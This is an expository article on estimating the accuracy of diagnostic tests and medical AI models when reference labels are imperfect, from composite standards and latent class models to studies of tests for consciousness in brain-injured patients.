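When two raters give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The two dental specialists who disagreed on 22% of teeth must therefore have had an average error rate of at least 11%, however their errors were related. High agreement, however, does not guarantee a low error rate. Suppose 100 of 200 teeth are diseased but only 27 of the lesions show on an X-ray. Two readers who flag exactly those 27 teeth have a kappa of 1 but a sensitivity of only 27%.

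That sensitivity is realistic. In a study of 67 teeth from human cadavers, which Alkhattab and Bokhary use as their main evidence, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the lesions visible in tissue under a microscope. With cone-beam CT, they found 89%. Training readers to apply the same criteria to X-rays would improve their agreement but would not reveal the lesions that X-rays do not show.

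Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what this could mean for a model. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 against people's readings of the same X-rays, and that those readings find 27% of diseased teeth. If the model flags 90% of the diseased teeth that the readers found and 2% of those they missed, its sensitivity for the disease is

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26.

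They present this as a scenario and warn against using it to correct published results. The scenario assumes that the model responds to disease only as far as the readers did. A model that had learned to use faint signs that people ignore would do better, but a study that scores it against the same readers could not show this. The answer also depends heavily on the 27%, which comes from a small study of cadavers. If we instead used 55%, the figure for X-rays in living patients when compared with cone-beam CT, the model's sensitivity would be 0.50.

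The commercial product family that scored 92.3% against readings of the same images and 47.9% against cone-beam CT illustrates the gap, but the change of reference may not explain all of it. The first figure comes from only 20 X-rays showing 60 teeth, with one expert and one trainee as the reference, and the second comes from 334 X-rays showing 339 teeth. Alkhattab and Bokhary caution that the evaluations also differed in their patients, design and conditions.

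The earlier estimate that such a product would find about 51% of the lesions visible on CT assumed that people can see 55% of those lesions on X-rays. Clinicians in the second evaluation found 65.3% of the diseased teeth, which raises the estimate to about 60%. The product found only 47.9%, so it probably missed some lesions that people could see on the X-rays, as well as those that nobody could.

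## Can several imperfect references be combined to estimate the truth?

Evaluators often have several flawed tests for a disease and no accurate one. They can combine the results by a fixed rule into a single label, called a *composite reference standard*. The simplest rules are "positive if any test is positive" and "positive if all tests are positive".

The table applies these rules to tests that each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with independent errors, in a population where 10% of people have the disease. The last two columns show how a perfect model would score against each reference.

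| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | Perfect model's apparent sensitivity | Perfect model's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 95% | 64% | 98% |
| Either of two positive | 96% | 90% | 52% | 99.5% |
| Both of two positive | 64% | 99.8% | 97% | 96% |
| At least two of three positive | 90% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

The "either" rule finds nearly every patient, but it also includes the false positives of both tests. Because the disease is uncommon, almost half of the people it labels positive are healthy, and a perfect model looks worse against this rule than against a single test. The "both" rule removes nearly all the false positives but misses more than a third of the patients.

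The "either" rule works well if the tests hardly ever give false positives. *Sensitivity of ID NOW and RT–PCR for detection of SARS-CoV-2* used it for COVID-19 tests for this reason. If each test in the example had a specificity of 99.9%, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity would be 98% instead of 52%.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of combining tests. If both tests miss the same patients, the sensitivity of the "either" rule stays at 80%. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that this rule gains the most sensitivity when the tests tend to miss different patients. Its specificity is highest when their false positives fall on the same healthy people. The "both" rule is most sensitive when the tests miss the same patients, and most specific when their false positives fall on different healthy people.

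A composite reference should leave out the test under evaluation. *Non-Invasive Cytology Brush PCR Diagnostic Testing in Mucosal Leishmaniasis* evaluated a new way of taking samples for a parasitic infection, and counted a lesion as infected if any two of four tests were positive. One of the four was the new test, which introduces incorporation bias. *Evaluation of the positive predictive value of a rapid Immunochromatographic test* (Floch, Goret and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem with a rapid test for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning. It counted a sample as positive if bacteria grew in culture, or if PCR and ELISA were both positive. In 609 stool samples, culture found 19 cases, and PCR and ELISA together added six.

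### Latent class models

A latent class model estimates the accuracy of each test from the data, whereas a composite applies the same rule however accurate the tests are. The model assumes that every patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, usually interpreted as "diseased" and "healthy", and that each test has its own sensitivity and specificity. The basic version also assumes that the tests' errors are independent within each class. Any agreement between tests beyond chance then comes from disease status, so the pattern of agreement helps to estimate their accuracy.

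Let p be the prevalence, and Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity of each of three tests. The probability that a patient is positive on the first two and negative on the third is

p·Se₁·Se₂·(1 − Se₃) + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)·Sp₃.

The first term covers patients with the disease and the second covers those without it. The other seven patterns have similar formulas. The table shows the expected numbers among 10,000 patients if the prevalence is 30% and every test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

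| Results of the three tests | Diseased | Healthy | Total | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 2,187 | 7 | 2,194 | 99.7% |
| Two positive (each of three patterns) | 243 | 63 | 306 | 79% |
| One positive (each of three patterns) | 27 | 567 | 594 | 5% |
| None positive | 3 | 5,103 | 5,106 | 0.1% |

An analyst sees only the totals. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data given p, Se and Sp, calculated by multiplying the pattern probabilities of all patients. Software searches for the values that maximize it, and these values give each patient's chance of disease. The model fits the data equally well if the two classes are swapped, so the analyst also has to assume that the tests do better than chance.

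The estimates can be unique only if the data contain at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two yes-or-no tests sort patients into four cells, but only three of the counts are independent because all four must add up to the total. The five unknowns are the two sensitivities, the two specificities and the prevalence, so the results of two tests alone do not give a unique answer.

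| Design | Free cells | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Five tests, one population | 31 | 11 |

When two tests are compared in one population, the same table of results could mean that the first test is perfect and the second makes all the errors, or the reverse. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of 93 wound samples, had this problem. The estimates from a model of PCR and culture depended on the software's starting values, so the researchers relied on a model that included Gram stain as a third test. But a three-test model has as many unknowns as the table has independent counts, so it will usually fit the data perfectly whether or not its assumptions are true.

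The statisticians S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter published the design with two populations in 1980. The second population adds three cells but only one unknown, its prevalence. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* lists three assumptions behind the design:

- each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations;
- the tests' errors are independent, given the true state;
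- the prevalence differs between the populations.

If the prevalence were the same, the second table would only repeat the first. But populations with very different prevalences often differ in other ways. Patients in a hospital may have more advanced disease than people at a screening clinic, which makes the disease easier to detect and violates the first assumption.

### When the tests share errors

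Suppose evaluators have a radiologist's readings, the output of an imaging model trained on such readings, and a blood test. Half of the patients have the disease, and each reference is right in 80% of cases, both for patients with the disease and for those without it. The blood test's errors are independent of the others', but the radiologist and the imaging model are wrong together in 12% of cases, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

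A latent class model that assumes independence estimates that the radiologist and the imaging model are right in 91% of cases and the blood test in 72%. It counts the mistakes that the radiologist and the imaging model share as evidence of their accuracy, and lowers its estimate for the blood test, the only independent test. With seven unknowns and seven free cells, the latent class model fits the data perfectly, so the fit can't reveal that the independence assumption is wrong.

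With four or more tests, analysts can check the model's fit, but the checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, the first two of which had correlated errors among patients with the disease. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings and fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the two correlated tests by 9 percentage points, and by as much as 40 in some settings.

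Three common checks detected a problem in only 65% to 74% of datasets, and they were much worse at finding the cause. One widely used plot identified the correlated pair 12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other two tests 65% of the time. This is probably because agreement between the correlated tests raises their estimated accuracy in the model, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained. An analyst who followed the plot would often adjust for correlation between the wrong tests.

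### Five tests for *Campylobacter*

Culture misses some *Campylobacter* infections because the bacterium is fragile and can die before it grows in the laboratory. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, fitted models with three different assumptions to the same data from 623 French patients, which included results from culture, PCR and three antigen tests.

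The first model assumed independent errors. The second included an unobserved quantity for each patient that made all five tests more or less likely to be positive, and in the third this quantity affected only the three antigen tests. The researchers compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

| Assumption | Predicted number positive on all five tests (41 observed) | Improvement in AIC | Overall fit tests |
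|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 34.2 | – | Rejected the model |
| All five tests correlated | 42.4 | 17.6 | Rejected the model |
| Only the antigen tests correlated | 40.2 | 29.6 | Did not reject it |

The third model estimated the prevalence at 10.5%, compared with 9.0% by culture alone, and the sensitivity of culture at 82.1% (95% confidence interval 70.2% to 90.1%). The interval is wide because the estimate implies that culture missed only about a dozen infections. The two best antigen tests each had sensitivity and specificity above 97%. Using culture as the reference would have understated the positive predictive values of the new tests by 12% to 18%.

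Two things besides its fit support the third model. The antigen tests work in similar ways, so there was a biological reason to expect them to share errors, and leaving out any one of them barely changed the estimates. But the overall fit tests came close to rejecting the model, and a separate check still found unexplained correlation between two pairs of tests.

These estimates can also help judge a composite. *Evaluation of CAMPYLOBACTER QUIK CHEK™ rapid membrane enzyme immunoassay* used almost the same composite as Floch and colleagues and described its accuracy as unknown. An earlier analysis of the French data, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, put the specificity of culture at 99.6%. The other four tests had sensitivities of at least 85.2% and specificities of at least 95.8%. If errors were independent, the composite would therefore have a sensitivity of at least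 95% and a specificity of at least 99%. Its sensitivity would be lower if some samples contained too few bacteria for any test to detect.

### Applying the same model to raters

A latent class model can treat human raters as tests. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published such a method in 1979 and illustrated it with anaesthetists' assessments of patients. Their method starts with a rough label for each case, such as the majority vote, and uses these labels to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

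The outcome can differ from a majority vote. Suppose positive and negative cases are equally common, one rater is right 95% of the time, and two others are right 70% of the time. If the first says "positive" and the others say "negative", the odds that the case is positive are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)², or about 3.5 to 1, so the method gives a 78% chance that the first rater is right.

STAPLE, which Simon Warfield and colleagues published in 2004, does the same for outlines drawn on medical images. It treats each pixel as a case and estimates each expert's sensitivity and specificity together with the probable true outline. Independence is doubtful here, because an expert who draws outlines too large makes the same mistake on many neighbouring pixels. If two of three experts do this, the estimated outline may also be too large.

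Neither method can correct a mistake that all the raters share. In the earlier panel example, one case in ten misled every reader, and each reader was right 85% of the time. If half the cases are positive and the misleading cases are split evenly between positives and negatives, a latent class model would estimate that each of three such readers is right about 95% of the time.

### What does the hidden class represent?

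The main objection to latent class models is that the hidden class is whatever best explains the agreement between the tests, which is not necessarily the disease. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* stresses that all the tests must therefore correspond to the same disease state. If three radiologists read the same X-rays, the hidden class may be "looks abnormal on an X-ray", which leaves out tumours that X-rays do not show.

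Tests for the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* show how this can happen. Some detect the bacterium, some the gene for its toxin, and some the toxin, but people can carry the bacterium without being ill from it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 carry the bacterium and 80 of those have the toxin. If evaluators fit a two-class model to three accurate tests for the bacterium and one perfect test for the toxin, the hidden class will be patients who carry the bacterium. The model will therefore estimate the toxin test's sensitivity at about 40% (80 of 200), even though the test detects every patient with the toxin. *Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test for Clostridioides difficile* avoided this by using four classes, which separated patients with the toxin from those who only carried the bacterium or the toxin gene.

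People who use these models reply that knowledge of the tests can tie the hidden class to the disease. Asselineau and colleagues consider the approach meaningful when the condition is clearly defined and the tests have an established biological basis, as with many infections. Analysts can also fix some of the unknowns or, in a Bayesian model, give them a range of plausible values from earlier research, called a *prior*. Priors let them analyse even two tests in one population, but the answer depends heavily on the priors, and adding patients does not remove that dependence.

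Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, used such knowledge for the 320 Thai patients with suspected melioidosis discussed earlier. The bacterium does not normally live in healthy people, so they fixed the specificity of culture at 100%. They then compared three ways of analyzing the results of culture and four antibody tests.

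| | Culture treated as the truth | Independent errors | Antibody tests correlated in infected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 37.2% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Sensitivity of culture | 100% (assumed) | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Sensitivity of the ELISA antibody test | 82.4% | 77.1% | 75.6% |
| Specificity of the ELISA antibody test | 73.1% | 99.4% | 97.9% |

The independence model predicted that 49 patients would be positive on all five tests, but 69 were, so the researchers preferred the model with correlation. Allowing for correlation changed every sensitivity and specificity by less than four percentage points, far less than dropping the assumption that culture is perfect did. This does not fully answer the objection, though, because four of the five tests measure antibodies. If people still have antibodies from an earlier infection, the hidden class could include some who are not ill with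 melioidosis now.

The researchers therefore also looked at what happened to the patients in hospital. Besides the 119 with positive cultures, 34 probably had melioidosis, mostly because ultrasound showed typical abscesses. Another 83 possibly had it, because they improved on suitable antibiotics or died before improving. The true number of infections could be from 153 to 236, which means culture detected between 50% and 78% of them. This range includes the model's estimate of 60.2% but is much wider, and it does not rely on the antibody tests.

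Such bounds are often easier to defend than a single estimate. If a yes-or-no reference is right in a share r of cases and a model agrees with it in a share a, the model's true accuracy lies between a + r − 1 and 1 − |a − r|, however the model's errors and the reference's errors are related. If the reference is a single reader who is right 85% of the time, 90% agreement puts the model's accuracy between 75% and 95%. With the same agreement, a majority vote that is right 94% of the time narrows the range to 84–96%.

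Evaluators can also calculate bounds from a latent class model by varying the assumed correlation between errors. In the radiologist example, the imaging model's estimated accuracy is 91% if its errors are independent of the radiologist's and 80% if both are wrong in 12% of cases. An evaluator who could not rule out either assumption should report the whole range. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, cites studies in which latent class models with different assumptions about correlation all fitted well but gave different estimates. A good fit therefore does not justify reporting only one model.

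### Checking a random subsample

If a better reference exists but is too expensive to use on everyone, evaluators can use it on a random subsample. This avoids most of the assumptions of latent class models.

Suppose software has extracted labels for 10,000 scans from radiology reports, and a model agrees with 82% of them. Evaluators then choose another 500 scans at random from the same source and obtain both the software's label and a careful panel diagnosis for each. The model agrees with the software on 410 of these scans but with the panel on only 380. The software's labels therefore overstate the model's accuracy by 30/500, or 0.06, and the corrected estimate is 0.82 − 0.06 = 0.76.

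This is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The evaluators could have ignored the cheap labels and used only the panel's diagnoses, which matched the model's in 380 of 500 cases and so also give 0.76. Using both references makes the estimate more precise. If they disagree about whether the model was right in 50 of the 500 cases, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points instead of 3.7. Without the cheap labels, the evaluators would have needed about 880 panel diagnoses to match that precision.

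The correction works even if the model and the cheap labels share errors, because the subsample measures the resulting bias directly. But cheap labels that predict the panel's labels poorly add noise. If the references disagreed in half of the cases, the simple formula would give a wider margin of error than the panel's labels alone, so later versions of the method give such labels less weight. The panel's errors also remain in the result, since 0.76 estimates how often the model would agree with the panel.

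In *two-phase verification*, evaluators can check a larger share of some groups than others, provided that they adjust for the difference. For example, if a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, evaluators might give the better test to a random 300 of the flagged patients and a random 450 of the other 9,000.

| | Patients | Checked | Diseased among those checked | Estimated number diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
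| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 800 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 | 9 (2%) | 180 |

The estimated sensitivity is 800/980, or 82%. An evaluator who used only the checked patients without adjusting would report 240/249, or 96%. The 82% is imprecise because it depends on a count of nine missed cases, and the uncertainty in that count alone gives a range from about 70% to 91%.

The calculation also assumes that the checked patients represent their group. That holds if evaluators choose them at random, but not if doctors order the better test for unflagged patients who seem ill. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 statistical methods for estimating accuracy when only some patients have had the gold-standard test. Many of these methods make different assumptions about why the other patients did not have that test, and researchers had rarely used the methods in clinical studies.

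### Two newer machine learning methods

Some recent methods use machine learning to estimate missing or doubtful labels. *SUDO* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for data without reference labels, such as records from a new hospital. SUDO takes a group of cases to which a model gave similar scores and temporarily labels them all positive. It trains a classifier to distinguish them from known negative cases, and tests the classifier on other data with trusted labels. It then repeats the process with the group labelled negative. If the classifier does much better with one label than the other, that label is probably correct for most of the group. If it does about equally well with both, the group is probably mixed and the model's predictions for it are unreliable.

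Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on skin photographs, microscope images of lymph nodes, product reviews, simulated data and cancer patients' clinical notes. On 656 skin photographs, its results correlated strongly with the true share of cancers in each group (−0.84 and −0.76 for two models). It also ranked the two models correctly, but a random ranking would be correct half the time. SUDO does not estimate a model's sensitivity or specificity, and it still needs some trusted labels. In a simulation, reversing half of those labels at random reduced the correlation from 0.99 to 0.33. This was an extreme test because such labels contain no information, so it is weak evidence of how SUDO handles ordinary label errors.

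In *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)*, Gutierrez and Papa (2026) propose a way to label cases where a new measurement disagrees with an imperfect reference. They assume that when the two agree, both are probably right. If each is independently wrong in 15% of cases, only about 3% of the labels they agree on are wrong. Five different classifiers are trained on the cases where the two agree, using other information about the patients, and then vote on the cases where they disagree.

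Gutierrez and Papa first tested EBLA on 569 breast tumour samples with known diagnoses, after adding random errors to two copies of the labels. With error rates of 15%, EBLA raised the accuracy of the labels from 85% to 97%. The test favoured EBLA because the errors were independent by design and the other information predicted the diagnosis very well.

Gutierrez and Papa then applied the method to 281 paired observations of 45 patients on ventilators who could not communicate. The new measurement estimated breathing effort, and the reference was a behavioural scale for breathlessness. Nobody knows which of these patients were in fact breathless. The reported rise in specificity, from 88% to 94%, came from 14 observations in which the measurement indicated breathlessness and the scale did not. The classifiers sided with the scale, so the measurement was probably wrong, yet the analysis counts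 these observations as true negatives. The 94% therefore describes the labels after the classifiers had corrected them, and is not evidence that the new measurement is more accurate than it first appeared. Gutierrez and Papa recommend the method only as a supplement to the uncorrected analysis.

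## How are predictions of consciousness tested in patients who cannot respond?

Some people who survive a severe brain injury wake from their coma but do not speak or follow instructions. Doctors need to know whether these patients are conscious, that is, whether they experience anything at all, because the answer affects pain treatment, rehabilitation and decisions about life support.

An autopsy can eventually show whether a prediction of Alzheimer's disease was correct, but no comparable check exists for consciousness. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have no independent way to find out whether patients who cannot respond are conscious, and that they would not need a test if they had one. Evaluators therefore use a diagnosis, a biomarker or a later outcome as the reference instead.

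Patients with *unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, formerly called the vegetative state, open their eyes but make only reflex movements. Patients in a *minimally conscious state* show inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Doctors add "minus" to the second diagnosis if the patient neither follows commands nor speaks intelligibly. These diagnoses classify patients by their behaviour, even though the names suggest levels of consciousness.

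### The bedside scale

The standard examination is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R). It tests hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal, and gives a total score from 0 to 23. The diagnosis depends on particular responses, not the total score. A patient is diagnosed as minimally conscious after one qualifying response on any of five subscales, and as unresponsive only if there are none.

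This is the "either" rule for combining tests. Examiners apply it again when they repeat the examination, ideally at least five times, and keep the best result. Repetition helps because these patients' alertness fluctuates. If a conscious patient gives a detectable response in 60% of examinations, the chance of detecting at least one response in five examinations is 99%. But if examiners mistake a reflex for a response in 3% of examinations, five examinations would mislabel 14% of unconscious patients. To limit such errors, the scale requires responses to recur, such as obeying a command in three of four trials.

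Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, used the scale to examine 103 Belgian patients whose clinical teams had already recorded a diagnosis. Of the 44 patients whose teams agreed they were unresponsive, 18 (41%) showed signs of consciousness on the scale. In eight of these patients, the only sign was a purposeful eye movement. The teams had disagreed about another 18 patients, and 16 of them also showed signs of consciousness on the scale.

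The 41% measures disagreement between two ways of observing behaviour, although researchers often call it a misdiagnosis rate. If the team's opinion were the reference, the same 18 patients would be the scale's false positives. The examiners knew the team's diagnosis, which may have led them to look harder for signs. They also examined each patient only once, so they may have missed some signs. With 44 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 56%. The result is still good evidence that routine observation misses behaviour, because the scale counts only responses that recur.

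Trained examiners mostly agree. *CRS-R Properties* (Giacino and Kalmar, 2006) reports a squared correlation of 0.84 between raters' total scores. *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness* cites an intraclass correlation of 0.72 for a Chinese version and a kappa of 0.99 for a Russian one. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *CRSR FAQs* (2020) says examiners need no certification, although experience appears to affect reliability.

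Similar total scores can lead to different diagnoses, since raising the vision score from 1 to 2 is enough to change the diagnosis from unresponsive to minimally conscious. Two experts who examine a conscious but completely paralysed patient will also agree that the patient does not respond.

### Following commands without moving

A patient who cannot move may still be able to follow an instruction mentally. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues recorded her brain activity with functional MRI while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain activity during each task was similar to that of healthy volunteers.

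Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such responses in 353 patients at six centres. They used functional MRI, EEG (which records electrical activity from the scalp) or both.

| Bedside examination | Response in brain recordings | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows commands | 43 | 69 | 112 |
| Does not follow commands | 60 | 181 | 241 |

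Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) followed them in the recordings. *Can she hear me?* applies this figure to patients diagnosed as unresponsive, but the 241 also include patients in the minimally conscious minus state, who already showed signs of awareness. Judging by the study's percentages, about 28 (20%) of the roughly 140 patients who were in a coma or unresponsive followed commands in the recordings. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for patients in general, because the centres did not recruit a representative sample and their rates ranged from 2% to 45%.

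A negative result is only weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. As the first row of the table shows, the recordings detected a response in only 38% of the patients who visibly followed commands. The tasks require several minutes of sustained attention, and the researchers set strict criteria to avoid false positives.

If the recordings miss command-following as often in patients who cannot show it at the bedside as in those who can, and never give a false positive, the true share of the 241 who follow commands would be 25%/0.38, or about 65%. With a false positive rate of 10%, it would be about 52%. Nobody can check these assumptions, so the calculation is only a reason not to conclude that the other 181 patients are unconscious.

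A latent class model would not help much either, because the tests agreed little more than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.09 to 0.15 between the scale and either kind of recording, and only 0.02 to 0.04 between functional MRI and EEG. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the two methods measure different things.

### PET scans that helped to make the diagnosis

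FDG-PET shows how much glucose each part of the brain uses. In 2014 Johan Stender and colleagues compared it with the CRS-R. *Diagnostic Developments in Differentiating Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome and the Minimally Conscious State* reports that unresponsive patients had low metabolism throughout the frontal and parietal association areas on both sides of the brain, while minimally conscious patients had some preserved activity there.

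*Whole‐brain glucose metabolic pattern differentiates minimally conscious state from unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the earlier PET work found a sensitivity of 93% for the minimally conscious state and predicted 74% of outcomes correctly. The 93% is the share of patients with bedside signs of consciousness whom PET also identified, so it does not measure how often PET is right about patients without such signs.

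Guo and colleagues tested PET against diagnoses that PET had helped to make. They used the CRS-R to examine 57 patients on five consecutive days. When a diagnosis was still in doubt, two doctors looked at the patient's PET scan and chose "minimally conscious" if it showed some preserved activity in the frontal and parietal areas. The researchers then derived a pattern of metabolism from the same scans, which separated the two diagnoses with an AUC of 0.77.

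This is incorporation bias, but it may be small. *Association between glymphatic dysfunction and glucose hypometabolism in chronic disorders of consciousness* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same hospital, reports that PET settled three of 41 diagnoses, all as minimally conscious. Its comparison of the two groups did not change without those three patients. If PET settled a similar share of diagnoses in the 2024 study, that would be about four patients. Even if the pattern had ranked those four perfectly, the AUC without them would still be about 0.74.

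A greater concern is that Guo and colleagues derived the pattern and its cut-off from the same 57 patients on whom they tested it, which usually makes a test look more accurate than it would be on new patients. The pattern correctly predicted whether 42 of the 57 patients would be conscious a year later. Based on the paper's counts, assuming that every patient would keep their original diagnosis would have been correct for about 43.

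In *Global glucose metabolism rate as diagnostic marker for disorder of consciousness*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) excluded patients with unclear diagnoses rather than using PET to settle them. This makes the diagnoses easier to tell apart, as excluding borderline patients does for a blood test. Among the remaining 46 patients, average metabolism in the better-preserved half of the cortex separated the two diagnoses with an AUC of 0.89. The best cut-off was 41% of normal.

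Liu and colleagues found that 41% of normal cortical activity was the level that best separated patients with bedside signs of consciousness from patients without them. They conclude that consciousness requires at least this level. Their data don't establish this, because the required level could be lower if some of the unresponsive patients were conscious.

### What recovery can show

Bayne and colleagues consider later recovery a reasonable outcome for judging these tests. If a test predicts who will recover, doctors and families can use it for planning even if nobody knows what it measures. But recovery is weak evidence about consciousness on the day of the test, because a patient who was unconscious then may improve later, and one who was conscious but unable to move may never recover.

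A test could also predict recovery by detecting how badly the brain is injured. Guo and colleagues cite figures in which 48% of minimally conscious patients regain effective communication or the use of objects, compared with 14% of unresponsive patients. Any measure of injury severity would probably predict some of that difference.

In some studies, the outcome adds little information to the original diagnosis. Liu and colleagues correctly predicted 88% of known outcomes, but they counted staying minimally conscious as a good outcome. By their counts, 22 of the 23 patients with good outcomes were already minimally conscious when they had the scan. Only one unresponsive patient recovered consciousness, so the study provides very little evidence about whether PET can identify unresponsive patients who will recover.

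Withdrawal of life support can distort the results further by making predictions self-fulfilling. Suppose 100 patients have a negative test, and 30 of them would regain consciousness if treatment continued. If doctors withdraw life support from 60 of the 100, regardless of their prospects, only about 12 will regain consciousness. The test will appear correct for about 88 patients instead of 70.

Guo and colleagues used an outcome scale that counts death as a failure to recover, which allows this error. Liu and colleagues put deaths in a separate category, which is better, but the survivors are still not a random sample because families and doctors are more likely to stop treatment when the outlook seems poor. Bodien and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their study, where everyone in the group with long-standing injuries had survived the initial illness. To judge how much stopping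 treatment affects a result, readers need to know how many patients died after it was stopped and whether the doctors who made the decision had seen the test results.

### A cut-off set on people who could report their experience

Researchers set the cut-off for the *perturbational complexity index* without using bedside diagnoses. They apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and record the electrical response with EEG. Software turns the response into a grid of ones and zeros that shows where and when the pulse caused significant activity, then measures how far the grid can be compressed. The score is low for a simple wave that looks much the same everywhere, because it compresses well, and high for a widespread response that differs between regions and changes quickly.

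Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the cut-off in 2016 using healthy volunteers and brain-injured people who could report, at the time or after waking, whether they had experienced anything. A cut-off of 0.31 perfectly separated the conscious conditions (wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia) from the unconscious ones (non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon). They then applied it to 81 patients with disorders of consciousness. The index was above 0.31 in 94.7% of minimally conscious patients and in 9 of 43 unresponsive patients.

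This is better than fitting a cut-off to bedside diagnoses, because mistakes in those diagnoses cannot affect the cut-off. It still assumes that 0.31 means the same in a badly injured brain as in a sleeping or anaesthetised one. It also assumes that volunteers who reported no experience had none, although some may have had experiences and forgotten them.

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same cut-off. The researchers who analysed the recordings did not know the patients' diagnoses. The index was above 0.31 in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients (a sensitivity of 92%) and in 4 of 11 unresponsive patients. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 65% to 99%.

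If the bedside scale is the reference, the four unresponsive patients whom the index classified as conscious are false positives, and the index has a specificity of only 64%. If the index is right, the scale missed four conscious patients. Their scores on the scale did not differ significantly from those of the other seven unresponsive patients. Sinitsyn and colleagues had outcomes for three of the four after six months. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved, but these outcomes are compatible with either explanation.

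Testing more patients of the same kind would not settle the question. Researchers can estimate the index's sensitivity because they accept that patients who respond purposefully are conscious. To estimate its specificity, they would need brain-injured patients whom they know to be unconscious, but they cannot identify such patients from a lack of behaviour. Sinitsyn and colleagues are therefore right to say only that the high values "might suggest" a hidden capacity for consciousness.

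### Machine learning on bedside labels

Most machine learning studies in this field train a model to reproduce the bedside diagnosis. *Classification of Level of Consciousness in a Neurological ICU Using Physiological Data* (Gomez, Shen and colleagues, 2022) used signals such as heart rate, breathing and temperature from 239 intensive care patients. AUCs for distinguishing unresponsive patients from those in the minimally conscious minus state were between 0.61 and 0.72. The labels came from notes of routine neurological examinations, so the modest scores could mean that the signals contain little information about consciousness or that the labels are poor.

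*Personalized models of disorders of consciousness reveal complementary roles of connectivity* (Zonca, Escrichs and colleagues, 2025) classified functional MRI recordings as coming from unresponsive, minimally conscious or healthy people with over 82% accuracy. Including healthy volunteers probably raised this figure, because their brains are easier to tell apart from injured brains than the two patient groups are from each other, and nobody doubts the volunteers' labels.

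Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From scales to circuits*, tried to remove mislabelled patients. They started with unresponsive patients who had very low CRS-R scores and measured how the connections between their brain regions differed from healthy people's. They classed the other unresponsive patients as "representative" if their connections were similar to this group's, and minimally conscious patients as representative if theirs were not. After a few rounds of refinement, 31 of 58 unresponsive patients and 23 of 30 minimally conscious patients remained.

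| Patients classified | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Representative patients only (54) | 90.2% |
| All patients (88) | 64.3% |

The 90.2% does not show that the model can diagnose patients, because the researchers selected patients by their brain connections and then tested whether brain connections could distinguish the two groups. Even with randomly assigned diagnoses, keeping only "unresponsive" patients with one kind of brain signal and "minimally conscious" patients with another would have produced two groups that are easy to tell apart. The result for all 88 patients is more informative, but it is poor given that calling every patient unresponsive would have been right 66% of the time.

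Chen and colleagues justify the selection by citing misdiagnosis rates of about 40%, but those rates describe the opinions of clinical teams, while the labels in this study came from the CRS-R. Removing doubtful cases can be sensible when training a model, but the test set should still include every patient, since a doctor cannot know in advance which patients are representative.

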